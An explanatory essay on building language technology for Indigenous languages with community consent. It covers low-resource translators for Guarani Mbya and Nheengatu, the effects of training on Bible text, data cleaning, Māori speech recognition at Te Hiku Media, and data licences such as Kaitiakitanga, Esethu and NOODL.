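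The participants proposed a button for flagging bad answers, a display of whose perspectives an answer includes or leaves out, and a way to trace sources. In tracing a source, they wanted to see who had taught the author, and who had taught that teacher. They explained that people can interpret the same proverb in very different ways, so they decide whether to trust a version by asking whom its author learned from. Their request is a good argument for co-design, in which the future users help design a tool, because an outside engineer would probably have added only a link to the source.

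The 22 educators, from two schools, disagreed on some points. Most found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of the part pineapple plantations played in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. They also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third suggested leaving it to each school. If a group this small can't settle the question in an hour, a whole people will need some procedure for choosing its tools. Zhao and colleagues combined the ideas into a design for a browser extension but left open who should govern it.

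### Does every language need the same tools?

Steven Bird, a computational linguist at Charles Darwin University in Australia, thinks outsiders go wrong before any workshop begins. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Bird argues that technologists treat the major Western languages as the model and assume Indigenous languages need "the standard technologies", such as speech recognition and machine translation. They then see a language without these as deficient and ask its speakers for data to fill the gap.

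In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird (2024) proposes an alternative approach to natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. His approach depends on how people use their languages. By his count, about 500 of the world's 7,000 languages have institutional support, such as schools and a standard spelling. The other 6,500 are mainly oral and local. Their speakers ask an elder instead of looking something up, and they use a second language, called a contact language, with outsiders. Bird thinks developers should build translators and speech recognisers for contact languages, and work out something different with the speakers of each oral language.

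In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), Bird suggests that software could translate a tsunami warning from French into English. People who know both English and Aboriginal English could then pass it on, and their multilingual neighbours could put it into the local languages. They could also fix bad advice, such as telling people in overcrowded houses to stand apart, when telling them to stay in their family groups might be more useful. If Bird is right, Google picked a sensible language variety to work on, even though it didn't let the speakers set the goal.

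Bird changed his mind after decades of building tools for endangered languages. In *Multiword Expressions and the Low-Resource Scenario* (2022), he recalls that his early attempts to collect data in an Indigenous community failed, and that he saw no obvious role there for speech recognition or translation. He later lived in Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia, where residents often showed newcomers around, partly to keep them away from sacred sites. He asked eight residents to record a tour in their language, Kunwinjku. They all followed the same route, which a senior elder had approved, and stopped at the same 18 places.

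The recordings last about 100 minutes and stay in the community. A newcomer plays them at the right spot and asks local people about anything unclear, so the recordings encourage conversation instead of replacing it. People had tended to stay away from Bird's earlier activities but were eager to join this one. Bird does not report how much other newcomers learned from the recordings. A method that suits 50 people in one place also may not suit a language with thousands of speakers in many towns.

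Some communities want the standard tools. Māori speakers contributed hundreds of hours of recordings to Te Hiku's speech recogniser. In Hawaiʻi, the Lauleo project gathered recordings from the public to improve Hawaiian speech-to-text. After the Guarani Mbya suspension, Pinhanez and colleagues turned to Nheengatu, where they found more interest in translation. They began setting up a collaboration with the professional translators who had translated Brazil's constitution into Nheengatu, hoping to help a small number of people translate more legal and medical texts. Translation from Nheengatu matters too, since people may need to report a crime or request a service in their own language.

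These examples show that some Indigenous languages have a use for such tools, but they conflict with Bird's argument less than they first appear to. Māori and Hawaiian both have schools and a standard written form. Nheengatu was once the common language of many ethnic groups across a large part of the Amazon, and Carraro and colleagues note that it has been co-official in one Brazilian municipality since 2002. Bird accepts that speakers of languages such as Irish and Zulu want language technology. Hutchinson and colleagues cite research in which speech technology was the tool people most wanted for contact languages, although a survey of six creole-speaking communities found that interest varied.

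The Guarani Mbya students don't fit neatly into either of Bird's groups, because they speak a small language at home, learn to write it at school and spend much of their time messaging on their phones. Their lack of interest in the translator seems to support Bird, but the translator was bad, and Nheengatu-speaking university students made more use of a better one. The Guarani Mbya students seemed to find word completion more useful, but that is also a standard tool. An outsider who refused them a translator because their language is mainly oral would be making the choice for them, as would one who assumed they needed it.

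Asking a community whether to build a tool is slow, and the community may say no. Bird warns researchers that they may spend years building relationships only to see the project shut down, and he suggests starting with a small pilot. The workshops with the Tenondé Porã were about the size of a pilot, which is partly why the community could end them with so little loss.

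## Building a first model from a few thousand sentences

The bad translator that the Guarani Mbya students tried was a starter model. Pinhanez and colleagues built it from about 3,000 sentences, most of them from one linguist's published work, without crawling the web for text in the language. That was far too little data for a useful translator, but a carefully cleaned set about twice that size produced a fairly good one for Nheengatu, a related language.

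### From a dictionary to a translator

Developers train a translator on parallel data, and a good dictionary contains a lot of it because it illustrates each word with a translated sentence. Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues took 2,230 sentence pairs from Robert Dooley's Guarani Mbya dictionary and another 1,022 from short stories, then added 245 texts from teaching materials. Their paper, *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data* (2024), reports that Dooley gave permission, but the community-led cycle also requires the community's approval for a starter model.

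The team then removed stray symbols and repeated sentences, and made sure no sentence appeared in both the training and test data. This left 3,155 pairs for training and 300 for testing. Only the stories came with an English version, so the team used a commercial program to translate the Portuguese half of the other pairs into English. Many of the English sentences treated as correct were therefore machine translations.

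They needed English because their base model translated German into English. Its developers had trained the 315-million-parameter model on about 28 million translated sentence pairs, plus more than 500 million in which software had produced one of the two sentences. German has little in common with Guarani Mbya, but the model could already write English sentences, so fine-tuning mainly had to teach it to read a new language. Domingues and colleagues also tried larger models that cover many languages, but these did worse. They suspect that a smaller model works better when none of the models has been trained on the language before.

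The team fine-tuned the model on the 3,155 pairs, going through them 50 times in batches of 32. They scored its translations with BLEU and chrF, which both run from 0 to 100. BLEU measures how many runs of one to four words in a translation also appear in a reference translation. chrF compares short runs of letters, so it gives some credit for the right word with the wrong ending. Before fine-tuning, the base model scored 1 on BLEU and 12 on chrF, which strongly suggests that it had not been trained on Guarani Mbya. Fine-tuning on 500 pairs raised the scores to 6 and 16, on 1,500 pairs to 8 and 20, and on all 3,155 pairs to 11 and 25.

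These scores don't measure whether anyone could use the translations, so Pinhanez and colleagues also had people rate all 300 outputs. The seven-point scale measured how useful each output would be to someone who knows the language and wants help with writing. About two-thirds were unusable, 28% needed a lot of correction, and 7% were usable without changes.

### Adding the Bible

The obvious source of more text was the New Testament, which gave the team another 6,340 Guarani Mbya pairs. Domingues and colleagues call this data "culturally toxic" for Indigenous languages, because missionaries translated the Bible as part of campaigns that did great harm to Indigenous peoples. They also recognise that it is sacred to many people, including some members of Indigenous communities. They tested its effect in the laboratory:

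| Text used for fine-tuning | BLEU, everyday sentences | chrF, everyday sentences | BLEU, Bible verses | chrF, Bible verses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 1 | 15 |
| Bible only | 7 | 20 | 24 | 46 |
| Dictionary, stories and schoolbooks | 11 | 25 | 3 | 21 |
| Bible first, then the other texts | 15 | 32 | 11 | 35 |
| All the texts at once | 15 | 32 | 28 | 50 |

The translator trained only on the Bible did badly on everyday sentences, even though it had twice as many training pairs as the dictionary-based one. But adding the Bible to the other texts raised scores on everyday sentences by about a third.

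The team then read all 300 everyday translations from the version trained on everything at once. They found possible traces of the Bible in 14 of them, or 4.7%. One sentence should have read "he killed three tapirs", but it came out as "he killed three of the jesus". In another, a man opens a door in a rock cliff, but in the translation he opens it "just as the stone was coming out of the tomb".

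Automatic scores can't detect this problem. The tapir sentence scored 24 on BLEU and 61 on chrF, well above the average for that translator. A good translation of another sentence, "My brother went and saw the snake", got the same two scores.

The 4.7% is a rough figure. Only two of the 14 outputs mention Jesus, and the team considers some of the others questionable, such as those containing "bagel" and "if i die, i die". The dictionary-based translator, which had no Bible text in its fine-tuning data, also translated one sentence as "has a lot of faith in him". Domingues and colleagues don't report a full count for that translator, so some of the other 12 outputs may be ordinary mistakes.

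They nevertheless advise against releasing the Bible-trained version widely. If a community urgently needs a translator, they suggest limiting this version to members who clearly understand the risks, and monitoring its output. For the general public, and especially for non-Indigenous users, they consider the dictionary-based version safer, because biblical phrases could misrepresent the culture and offend people. A filter could block the word "Jesus", but it would probably miss less obvious biblical references, such as the tomb. They leave the final decision to the people who speak the language.

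Ordinary errors, such as a silly mistake about a tapir, would bother users far more often than biblical ones, but a student can laugh at them. A missionary's vocabulary in a traditional story could hurt more, because it may remind her grandparents of what missionaries did.

More everyday sentences might make the Bible unnecessary as training data. Going from 1,500 to 3,155 everyday sentence pairs raised BLEU by 3 points and chrF by 5, while adding the whole New Testament (6,340 pairs) raised them by 4 and 7. If the scores kept rising at the same rate, about 2,300 more everyday pairs would help as much as the New Testament. A community could write that many, though it would take a lot of work.

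### Cleaning the Nheengatu data

For Nheengatu, the team had about 7,000 pairs, most of them example sentences from a dictionary. The first translator was only slightly better than the Guarani Mbya one. While rating its output, the researchers noticed that some of the expected answers were blank and others contained leftover dictionary notes. Their conversion of the source files had caused most of these errors.

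The translator had learned to reproduce flaws in its training data, sometimes giving no translation or adding bits of dictionary notation to a sentence. A few hundred blank answers would hardly matter among many millions of pairs, but they matter much more among 7,000, especially if the software goes through the data dozens of times. Developers of English models can collect everything they find online and rely on its volume, but Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues argue in *The Ethical Question* that Indigenous-language text on the web isn't comparable.

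The team checked every pair by hand, removing about 6% and fixing basic errors in about 10%. They then trained a new translator, whose mean BLEU score was 38.6, compared with 18.9 before. The human ratings improved as well:

| Rating of the output | Guarani Mbya | Nheengatu before cleaning | Nheengatu after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to use without correction | 7% | 18% | 48% |
| Usable with correction | 28% | 24% | 25% |
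| Unusable | 66% | 58% | 27% |

These figures exaggerate the benefit of cleaner training data, because the team cleaned the test sentences too. If the expected answer is blank, even a perfect translation scores zero, so fixing the answer raises the score even if the translator hasn't changed. The team also drew a new test set, of 227 sentences instead of 233, so the two translators weren't tested on the same set of sentences.

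A rough calculation suggests that the new test doesn't explain all of the improvement. Suppose the old test set had errors at the same rate as the rest of the data, and every faulty sentence scored 0. Removing 6% of the sentences and raising another 10% to a perfect 100 would lift the mean from 18.9 to about 31. Even these generous assumptions leave almost 8 points unexplained. Some of that could be luck in which sentences the team drew, but cleaner training data probably helped. Measuring how much would require running both translators on the same clean sentences.

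### Training on 39 languages at once

Developers often train one translation model on several languages together, hoping that what it learns from one will help with the others. Pinhanez and colleagues tested this with New Testament translations in 39 Indigenous languages. They fine-tuned a separate model for each language, then one for all 39. Average scores were similar, but the combined model's scores varied much more from sentence to sentence.

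When the team tested the combined translator on verses from its own training data, a large share of its translations were perfect. It had stored English verses and was retrieving them instead of translating, which the team calls "rogue memorization".

The cause was repetition in the data. The training set had 162,225 pairs but only about 6,400 different English verses, so each verse was the correct answer for an average of about 25 inputs in different languages. A model can do well on such data by memorising the English verses and learning just enough of each language to recognise which verse it has been given. A name such as Peter may be enough to identify the verse.

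The test verses came from the Gospel of Matthew, which shares many stories with two gospels in the training data, Mark and Luke. The model could therefore score well on Matthew by repeating a verse memorized from Mark, which would not help a student writing about a trip to the woods. The researchers found that rewording the English verses so that the same sentence recurred less often reduced the problem.

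Other evidence suggests that they went too far in concluding that training on many languages brings almost no benefit. Louchheim, Sotnichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Using Encipherment to Isolate Conditions for the Successful Fine-tuning*, note that the two best entries in a 2023 competition for translating Spanish into Indigenous American languages each trained on all 11 languages at once. To find out when this helps, they made artificial languages by replacing the words and word pieces in real text according to a fixed code. Applying two different codes to Spanish produced two languages with identical grammar and no shared vocabulary, while applying a single code to Spanish and Portuguese preserved the overlap in their vocabularies.

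Training on languages with many words in common often added more than five chrF points, compared with less than one for two languages with the same grammar but different words. However, shared vocabulary explained only part of the variation, and German and Dutch gained less than Spanish and Portuguese or Czech and Slovak.

Louchheim and colleagues also gave each language different sentences, so their data didn't have the repetition that caused memorisation in the Bible experiment, and the two studies don't conflict. A developer can try adding a related language if it shares a lot of vocabulary and the new sentences don't all have the same translations. Adding related languages hasn't yet helped the two Brazilian languages. Bible text from nine relatives of Guarani Mbya did no better than the Guarani Mbya Bible alone, and Carraro and colleagues found that adding Guarani–Spanish data made their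 Nheengatu translator very slightly worse.

Mixing languages also complicates consent. Domingues and colleagues point out that developers would have to persuade several communities, some historically distant from each other, to put their languages into the same model.

The widely varying scores that revealed the memorisation also raise a question about the cleaned Nheengatu translator. Its mean BLEU score was 38.6, with a standard deviation of 47.1. For scores between 0 and 100, the largest standard deviation possible with that mean is

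√(38.6 × (100 − 38.6)) ≈ 48.7

and it occurs only if every sentence scores either 0 or 100. Almost every translation must therefore have matched its reference nearly perfectly or hardly at all. Short sentences could explain much of this, because one different word in a four-word sentence leaves no matching run of four words. But the team split the data at random, and a dictionary may use nearly the same example under two headwords. If one copy ended up in the training data and the other in the test, the translator could simply have remembered the answer.

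Carraro and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap in their test of dictionary-style sentences. Removing the overlapping items lowered the chrF++ score only from about 64 to 62, so near-copies may not matter much. Sentence type matters more, since the open translator they published in 2026 scored only half as well on articles of the constitution.

### Why Nheengatu did better

Clean data alone doesn't explain why the Nheengatu translator was so much better than the Guarani Mbya one. Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez tested other explanations in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*. They used data from the same sources, cleaned it again, left out the Bible, and translated directly to and from Portuguese. The people who wrote the dictionaries and other sources consented to their use.

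This time the base model was NLLB-200, which Meta had trained on 200 languages, including Paraguayan Guarani. Before fine-tuning, it was equally poor at Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu. Afterwards, its chrF scores for translation into Portuguese were 40.2 from Guarani Mbya and 66.9 from Nheengatu. The gap was about the same for translation from Portuguese, and using a version of the model more than five times as large didn't reduce it.

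The Nheengatu translator had twice as much training data, so the researchers tried giving it less:

| Training pairs | chrF, Nheengatu into Portuguese | chrF, Guarani Mbya into Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| 6,699 | 66.9 | |
| 3,319 | 60.0 | 40.2 |
| 2,000 | 57.7 | |
| 1,000 | 50.5 | |
| 500 | 41.4 | |

With only 500 pairs, the Nheengatu translator did about as well as the Guarani Mbya translator did with 3,319. Gonçalves and colleagues think the languages' structure may explain this. Nheengatu borrowed heavily from Portuguese, has simpler word forms, and normally puts the verb between the subject and the object, as Portuguese does. Guarani Mbya has more complex verbs and often puts the verb last.

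The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Each language had its own test, and the Nheengatu sentences averaged 4.6 words, compared with 6.5 for Guarani Mbya. Stories may also be harder to translate than dictionary examples. A fairer comparison would use the same Portuguese sentences, translated into both languages by fluent speakers. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two languages, relied on automatic scores, and didn't rule out differences in the text itself as a cause.

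Even so, a developer who has seen the Nheengatu results shouldn't promise the same to another community with a similar dictionary. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the non-profit Endangered Languages Project warn against such overselling in a statement written with Pine (2026), *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*. They say companies may demonstrate a tool in English without explaining that almost no AI technology can yet reach that quality in any Indigenous language.

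### Half an hour of Baniwa

Fine-tuning also works for speech. Baniwa is an Indigenous language of the Upper Rio Negro region, where Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela meet. In *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa*, Duart, Fonseca and Chacón (2026) adapted a small version of OpenAI's Whisper with 1,373 recordings from a multimedia dictionary. The recordings total only 32 minutes because most are single words or short phrases. Whisper has no setting for Baniwa, so the researchers used the one for Spanish.

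The best version had a word error rate of 37.5% but a character error rate of only 7.45%, so many of the wrong words were probably close to the right spelling. Baniwa spelling marks a long vowel by doubling the letter, and missing a doubled letter makes the whole word count as wrong. A person transcribing dictionary recordings could correct such mistakes fairly quickly.

The true error rate may be higher than 37.5%, because that is the best result on the recordings Duart and colleagues used to choose a version of the model. They set aside 5% of the recordings, or about 70, to compare versions during training and another 5% for a final test, but they give no score for the final test. Further training raised the rate to 40%, though with so few recordings that is a difference of only about two words. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary conversation, in which people speak faster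 and run words together.

The researchers have not published the recordings, citing ownership and community access, and anyone who wants them needs the custodians' permission. The researchers describe no role for Baniwa speakers in choosing the tool, so the study is evidence that the method can work with very little speech, but not that the community-led cycle works.

### Depending on other people's crawls

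All of these translators and the Baniwa recogniser began with a base model trained partly on web data. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge this about modern translators such as their German–English one, and it is also true of Whisper. Critics can fairly object that community-led development depends on the web crawling its advocates criticise.

The argument that a base model contains nothing taken from the community holds for Guarani Mbya and the German–English model. It is less convincing for NLLB-200, which includes a close relative of Guarani Mbya, and it fails for a Māori project that uses Whisper. Pine and the two organisations describe a similar case, in which Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada from recordings copied from a religious publisher's website. They say this apparently broke the publisher's terms, and that Meta released the models without the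 speakers' knowledge or permission.

The reply also leaves out everyone else whose work went into the base model. A German journalist, for example, may never have agreed to let a company train on her articles. Her complaint is different from a claim that a people has authority over its language, and German speakers have governments and publishers to negotiate for them. Using the German–English model is therefore consistent with objecting to crawling only when it takes Indigenous knowledge, but not with believing that all training requires the author's permission.

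As with Whisper, refusing to use an existing base model gives nothing back to the people whose data went into it. But Pine and the organisations argue that open licences make the harm worse, because anyone can reuse language data that a company acquired without proper consent. The Baniwa recogniser, for example, started from weights that OpenAI trained partly on Māori speech.

The strongest reply is that the community controls what it adds. If it fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computer and keeps the result private, its sentences don't go into a company's next model. This protects the new data well but doesn't give the community full ownership of the model, and Pine and the organisations want communities to own both entirely. A community can own its 3,000 sentences, but the translator's ability to write English came from the base model, whose licence may limit how people use the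 translator.

Waiting for a company to add the language could take a long time and wouldn't avoid the dependence either. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents a translator for 1,600 languages, but Carraro and colleagues found that it didn't include Nheengatu. Developers can also put a grammar book into a chatbot's instructions and ask it to translate, but this still relies on a model that a company trained on web text. According to Carraro and colleagues, the method works mainly for translating out of an Indigenous language, and for languages that linguists have described in more detail.

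The tools that the Guarani Mbya students seemed to prefer to the translator don't need a base model. Word completion searched a list of dictionary words, and the next-word tool was a small classifier that the team trained on fragments of up to five words from its own sentences. Both were crude, and the dictionary didn't list words with all their prefixes and suffixes. Te Hiku trained its speech models from scratch, though it had hundreds of hours of recordings.

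Developers might also build a base model from text they have permission to use. Louchheim and colleagues cite earlier research in which even a model that had only learned to copy its input was a better starting point than random weights, so some of the benefit of a base model doesn't depend on crawled text. The European Parliament's proceedings, which they used in their experiments, contain about 60 million words in each of 21 languages. A translator trained on such official records might be a reasonable base, although it would have seen few sentences about subjects like tapirs. None of these studies tested such a translator on an Indigenous language. Until someone does, a community that rejects every crawled base model can still have a searchable dictionary and word completion, but probably not a useful translator from a few thousand sentences.

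## Collecting data under community supervision and licence

A dictionary and a few schoolbooks are enough for a starter model, but anything much better needs new material from living speakers. In the community-led cycle, the community supervises this collection. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, which has described its process in unusual detail, gathered enough speech to train its own recogniser and decides through its own licence who may use the recordings.

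### Ten days of reading aloud

Te Hiku has recorded Māori speakers since 1990, and its archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late 19th century. Te Hiku chose not to host the archive on the big video platforms because their terms required it to sign over certain rights. It built its own platform instead, which about 20 Māori radio stations now use. This account comes from Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article published by NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses.

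Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so Te Hiku wanted a speech recogniser. To train one, it needed recordings matched with the exact words spoken. The staff first explained the idea to elders, won their support, and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. Te Hiku most wanted to transcribe elders' voices, but there were too few elders, and the recogniser also had to understand children, middle-aged people and learners.

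In 2018 Te Hiku therefore opened the work to the public in a campaign called Kōrero Māori. Te Hiku reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days, and that they read over 200,000 phrases, about 80 each, for a total of more than 300 hours of speech. Contributors gave their recordings under the Kaitiakitanga licence, which commits Te Hiku to using them only for the benefit of Māori.

Other appeals to the public have gone much less well. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) describes a website where speakers of Tamazight, also called Berber, can translate sentences and check each other's work. Three organisations in Catalonia launched the site in January 2024. More than 40 million people speak Tamazight, but by 13 June 2025 only 286 had registered and only 66 had translated anything. They had contributed 6,421 translations, of which other users had approved 2,182. Over half the translations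 came from one launch weekend. The project also collected three hours of speech through Common Voice, Mozilla's public recording site.

People at workshops liked the idea but often said they didn't write Tamazight correctly. Many had never learned its official script, Tifinagh, and even those who wrote to their families in Latin letters thought their spelling wasn't good enough for a public dataset. Speakers and academics disagreed about how to label dialects. The publicity was mostly in Catalan, so it didn't reach most of the diaspora or nearly anyone in Morocco. Linguists and activists ended up doing most of the work.

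Te Hiku asked people to read aloud instead of composing a translation, and it had been broadcasting to many of them for almost 30 years. It also promised to guard the recordings, whereas Awal publishes its data for anyone to download. The two projects differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to that promise, and Öktem and Boudichat don't list openness among the things that put people off.

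They now plan to concentrate on academics and activists, which should bring in more sentences. But they noticed that elderly women in the diaspora spoke the dialects least mixed with other languages, and these women are unlikely to type translations into a website. One remedy they suggest is to let people contribute by voice on the same site.

### Who labels the recordings, and who can stop a release

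At Te Hiku, a recording can't go into a training or test set until a language specialist has transcribed and reviewed it and confirmed it is suitable. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that these specialists can remove offensive material and hold back knowledge that only certain people should have. One person transcribes and a senior expert checks the transcript. If they can't make out a passage, they discuss it, drawing on what they know of the speaker and the subject. They follow written guidelines on spelling, numbers and where one utterance ends and the next begins. Nine of the 11 people on the data science team were Indigenous when the paper appeared.

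Two or three of the specialists also check each new version of the recogniser by reading its transcripts. Three or four engineers study its error rates, and then the two groups meet. One version kept losing text when a second person started speaking. The specialists put together an hour of radio news to test for this, and the engineers made extra training examples by joining recordings of different speakers. The next version handled changes of speaker better and had a lower overall error rate.

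The specialists refused to release it. In the far north of New Zealand, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h* but still spell it *wh*. Earlier versions had learned this, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, since English speakers who say *h* usually also write *h*. The team then added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech from Kōrero Māori and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between Māori and English. This fixed the problem, and the recogniser went into service.

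The same version had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence. The specialists would have accepted that error, because the sentence is grammatical either way. An engineer looking only at the error rate would have seen two small spelling problems and an overall improvement, and would probably have released the model. A handful of expert employees stopped the release. They answer to Te Hiku's five iwi, but the wider community of speakers did not make the decision.

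Te Hiku has also had to ask other people for recordings, and in 2024 it reached an agreement with the public broadcaster RNZ. RNZ explains in the Māori part of its announcement that the two organisations signed an outline agreement in December 2023, and that Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, the archive that holds RNZ's old recordings, then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct conversations with individuals and iwi. The conditions on money and reuse came out of those talks. The first recordings in the deal came from a collection that was already open to the public. A crawler might have copied them in an afternoon, but Te Hiku spent months obtaining permission to use them.

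### What "92% accuracy" measures

Lee reports that Te Hiku's recogniser transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, gave the same 92% figure in the RNZ announcement and said the tools were better at Māori than those of the major technology companies. Neither explains how the accuracy was tested. If accuracy means 100% minus the word error rate, the error rates would be 8% and 18%.

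Te Hiku's research papers give slightly worse figures, with more detail about their source. According to Leoni and colleagues, the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. Te Hiku measured both rates itself on Te Taumata, a set of test recordings that it also made.

It had good reason to make one, because Duncan and colleagues found that the Māori section of FLEURS, the usual public test, was full of learners' mistakes. Its sentences mention Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. The speakers also misread some sentences. One said *tino haehae kē kaiako* instead of *tino hiahia te kaiako*. A recogniser that transcribed this speaker exactly would lose marks, because FLEURS scores it against the sentence the speaker was meant to read.

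Te Taumata consists mainly of interviews and conversations, with people interrupting each other and giving one-word answers:

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS, Māori part |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The team divided the test data into smaller tests. The most important contains speech from four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Others cover younger speakers, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between the two languages. For the test of mixed speech, the team had to use recordings of community meetings, where men do most of the talking, so ten of the 13 voices are male.

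Duncan and colleagues compared successive versions of their recogniser with two versions of Whisper and with MMS, a multilingual model from Meta. Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for each Whisper model and 1,000 million for MMS. Successive versions improved steadily on the oldest speakers. They got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech, which the team accepted because the community's priority was the sound of the elders. They also got steadily worse on FLEURS.

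The team thinks this is because FLEURS contains no speech like the elders'. That is plausible, though the model may simply have become worse at formal sentences read aloud. Te Taumata also gives Te Hiku's model an advantage over Whisper, because Te Hiku drew both the test and much of the training data from its own archive. It is the right test for a broadcaster that wants to transcribe that archive, but a weaker guide to how well the recogniser would work elsewhere in New Zealand. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings lean towards the dialect of the far north.

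### The Kaitiakitanga licence

*Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes the organisation as the caretaker of the recordings, not their owner. It must manage them, and any tools it builds from them, according to *tikanga*, or Māori custom. Any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku doesn't publish the data, and it decides each request for access according to tikanga.

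The licence has several versions for different products. Outside developers must sign a legally binding agreement before they can send audio to Te Hiku's speech tools through the Papa Reo programming interface. According to Kukutai, the agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription service, similarly bans building Māori datasets and language models. Without these bans, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the service and train a rival speech recogniser on the transcripts.

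Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also protects customers, who remain guardians of the recordings they submit and decide whether Te Hiku may learn from them.

The terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, contrast most clearly with those of a chatbot that trains on conversations by default. A learner reads a phrase, and the app scores it on the phone itself. Te Hiku Media receives neither the recording nor any information about it unless the learner explicitly chooses to share it. If she does, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recording, her scores and her progress in the app. It may use them to improve its pronunciation and speech models and for Māori-led research.

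Rongo therefore has a retraining loop much like the standard cycle's, except that data leaves the phone only if the user acts. This probably means Te Hiku gets fewer recordings. Each user still chooses individually, but the choice exposes little that belongs to anyone else, because learners are repeating set phrases rather than telling family stories.

All the versions describe the licence as "living", meaning that Te Hiku can change it. This lets the organisation respond to new kinds of misuse, but a developer who builds a product on the speech tools can't be sure that next year's terms will allow the product. The developer has to trust Te Hiku, much as users of a chatbot have to trust the company that runs it.

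### Two African licences

Open licences, by contrast, give everyone permission in advance, so the owner doesn't have to handle individual requests. Under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), for example, anybody may copy, change and sell a dataset as long as they credit the source. The designers of newer licences object that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power. A student in Nairobi and a multinational company can both download the same recordings, but the company can turn them into a product sooner because it already has the servers.

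Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, deal with this by charging some users. The South African company Lelapa AI and several partners paid eight people to read aloud from a government magazine in isiXhosa, a South African language, and recorded ten hours of speech. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies need a separate commercial licence, which is free for African companies and carries a fee for others. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in Africa, or if its largest shareholding is African. The fees may be spent only on making more datasets in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, other African languages.

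The group projected that the dataset could grow from ten hours to 893 in a year. It assumed that licence income would start at 1% of the original cost per month and rise by 20% each quarter. Over four quarters, that comes to

3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16% of the original cost.

If ten hours were recorded for the original cost, 16% of that cost would pay for fewer than two more. The 893 hours must depend on much cheaper recording or much higher sales than these assumptions imply. Rajab and colleagues present this as a projection and report no actual licence income, so there is little evidence yet that the model can pay for itself.

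The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) sets terms that depend on the user's country. The lawyers Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed it after consulting African language communities. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), an analysis that Mozilla commissioned, explains the terms. All users must credit the source and share any adapted version under the same licence. Users in developing countries, meaning any that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, have no further obligations. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, computing time, training, or a role in building the system.

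A licensee's country is a rough measure of its power. Tarkowski points out that the extra duties don't apply to China, home to several of the largest AI companies. In *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by the Kenyan law research centre CIPIT, the definition of a recipient requires both citizenship and residence in a developing country. A Kenyan student in Berlin might therefore owe a benefit for recordings of her own language while a large company in Shanghai owes nothing. Lelapa AI objected to this dividing line during the consultation and drew the line around Africa in its own licence.

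| Licence | Who may use the data | Who gets paid | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Anyone, for any purpose, with credit | Nobody | The copyright owner |
| Kaitiakitanga | Those whose request Te Hiku approves | No fixed fee; benefits must return to the source community | Te Hiku, by refusing access or relying on a signed agreement |
| Esethu | Anyone for non-commercial work; companies by agreement | A fund for new recordings, from non-African companies' fees | The organisations that made the dataset |
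| NOODL | Anyone, but users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit | The provider, in money or in kind | The provider |

In the last column, the people who speak the language appear only through an organisation. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi. Esethu's commercial contract is between the partners that made the dataset, and the roughly 8 million native speakers of isiXhosa belong to neither. NOODL's designers want communities to choose the benefit, but the licence doesn't require it. NOODL's first dataset is of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with 5 million speakers, and people who had helped create it chose the licence in workshops on how to share the recordings.

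### Where these licences are in use

As of April 2026, the Dholuo recordings were the only dataset under NOODL, according to Tarkowski. The Kaitiakitanga licence has influenced others more than they have used it directly. Its text is under copyright, and nobody may adopt it without Te Hiku's approval. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five other Māori licences based on it, and Rajab and colleagues name it and NOODL as inspirations for theirs. Te Hiku Media says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, last updated in October 2023, that its small team can't answer every enquiry and puts Indigenous communities first.

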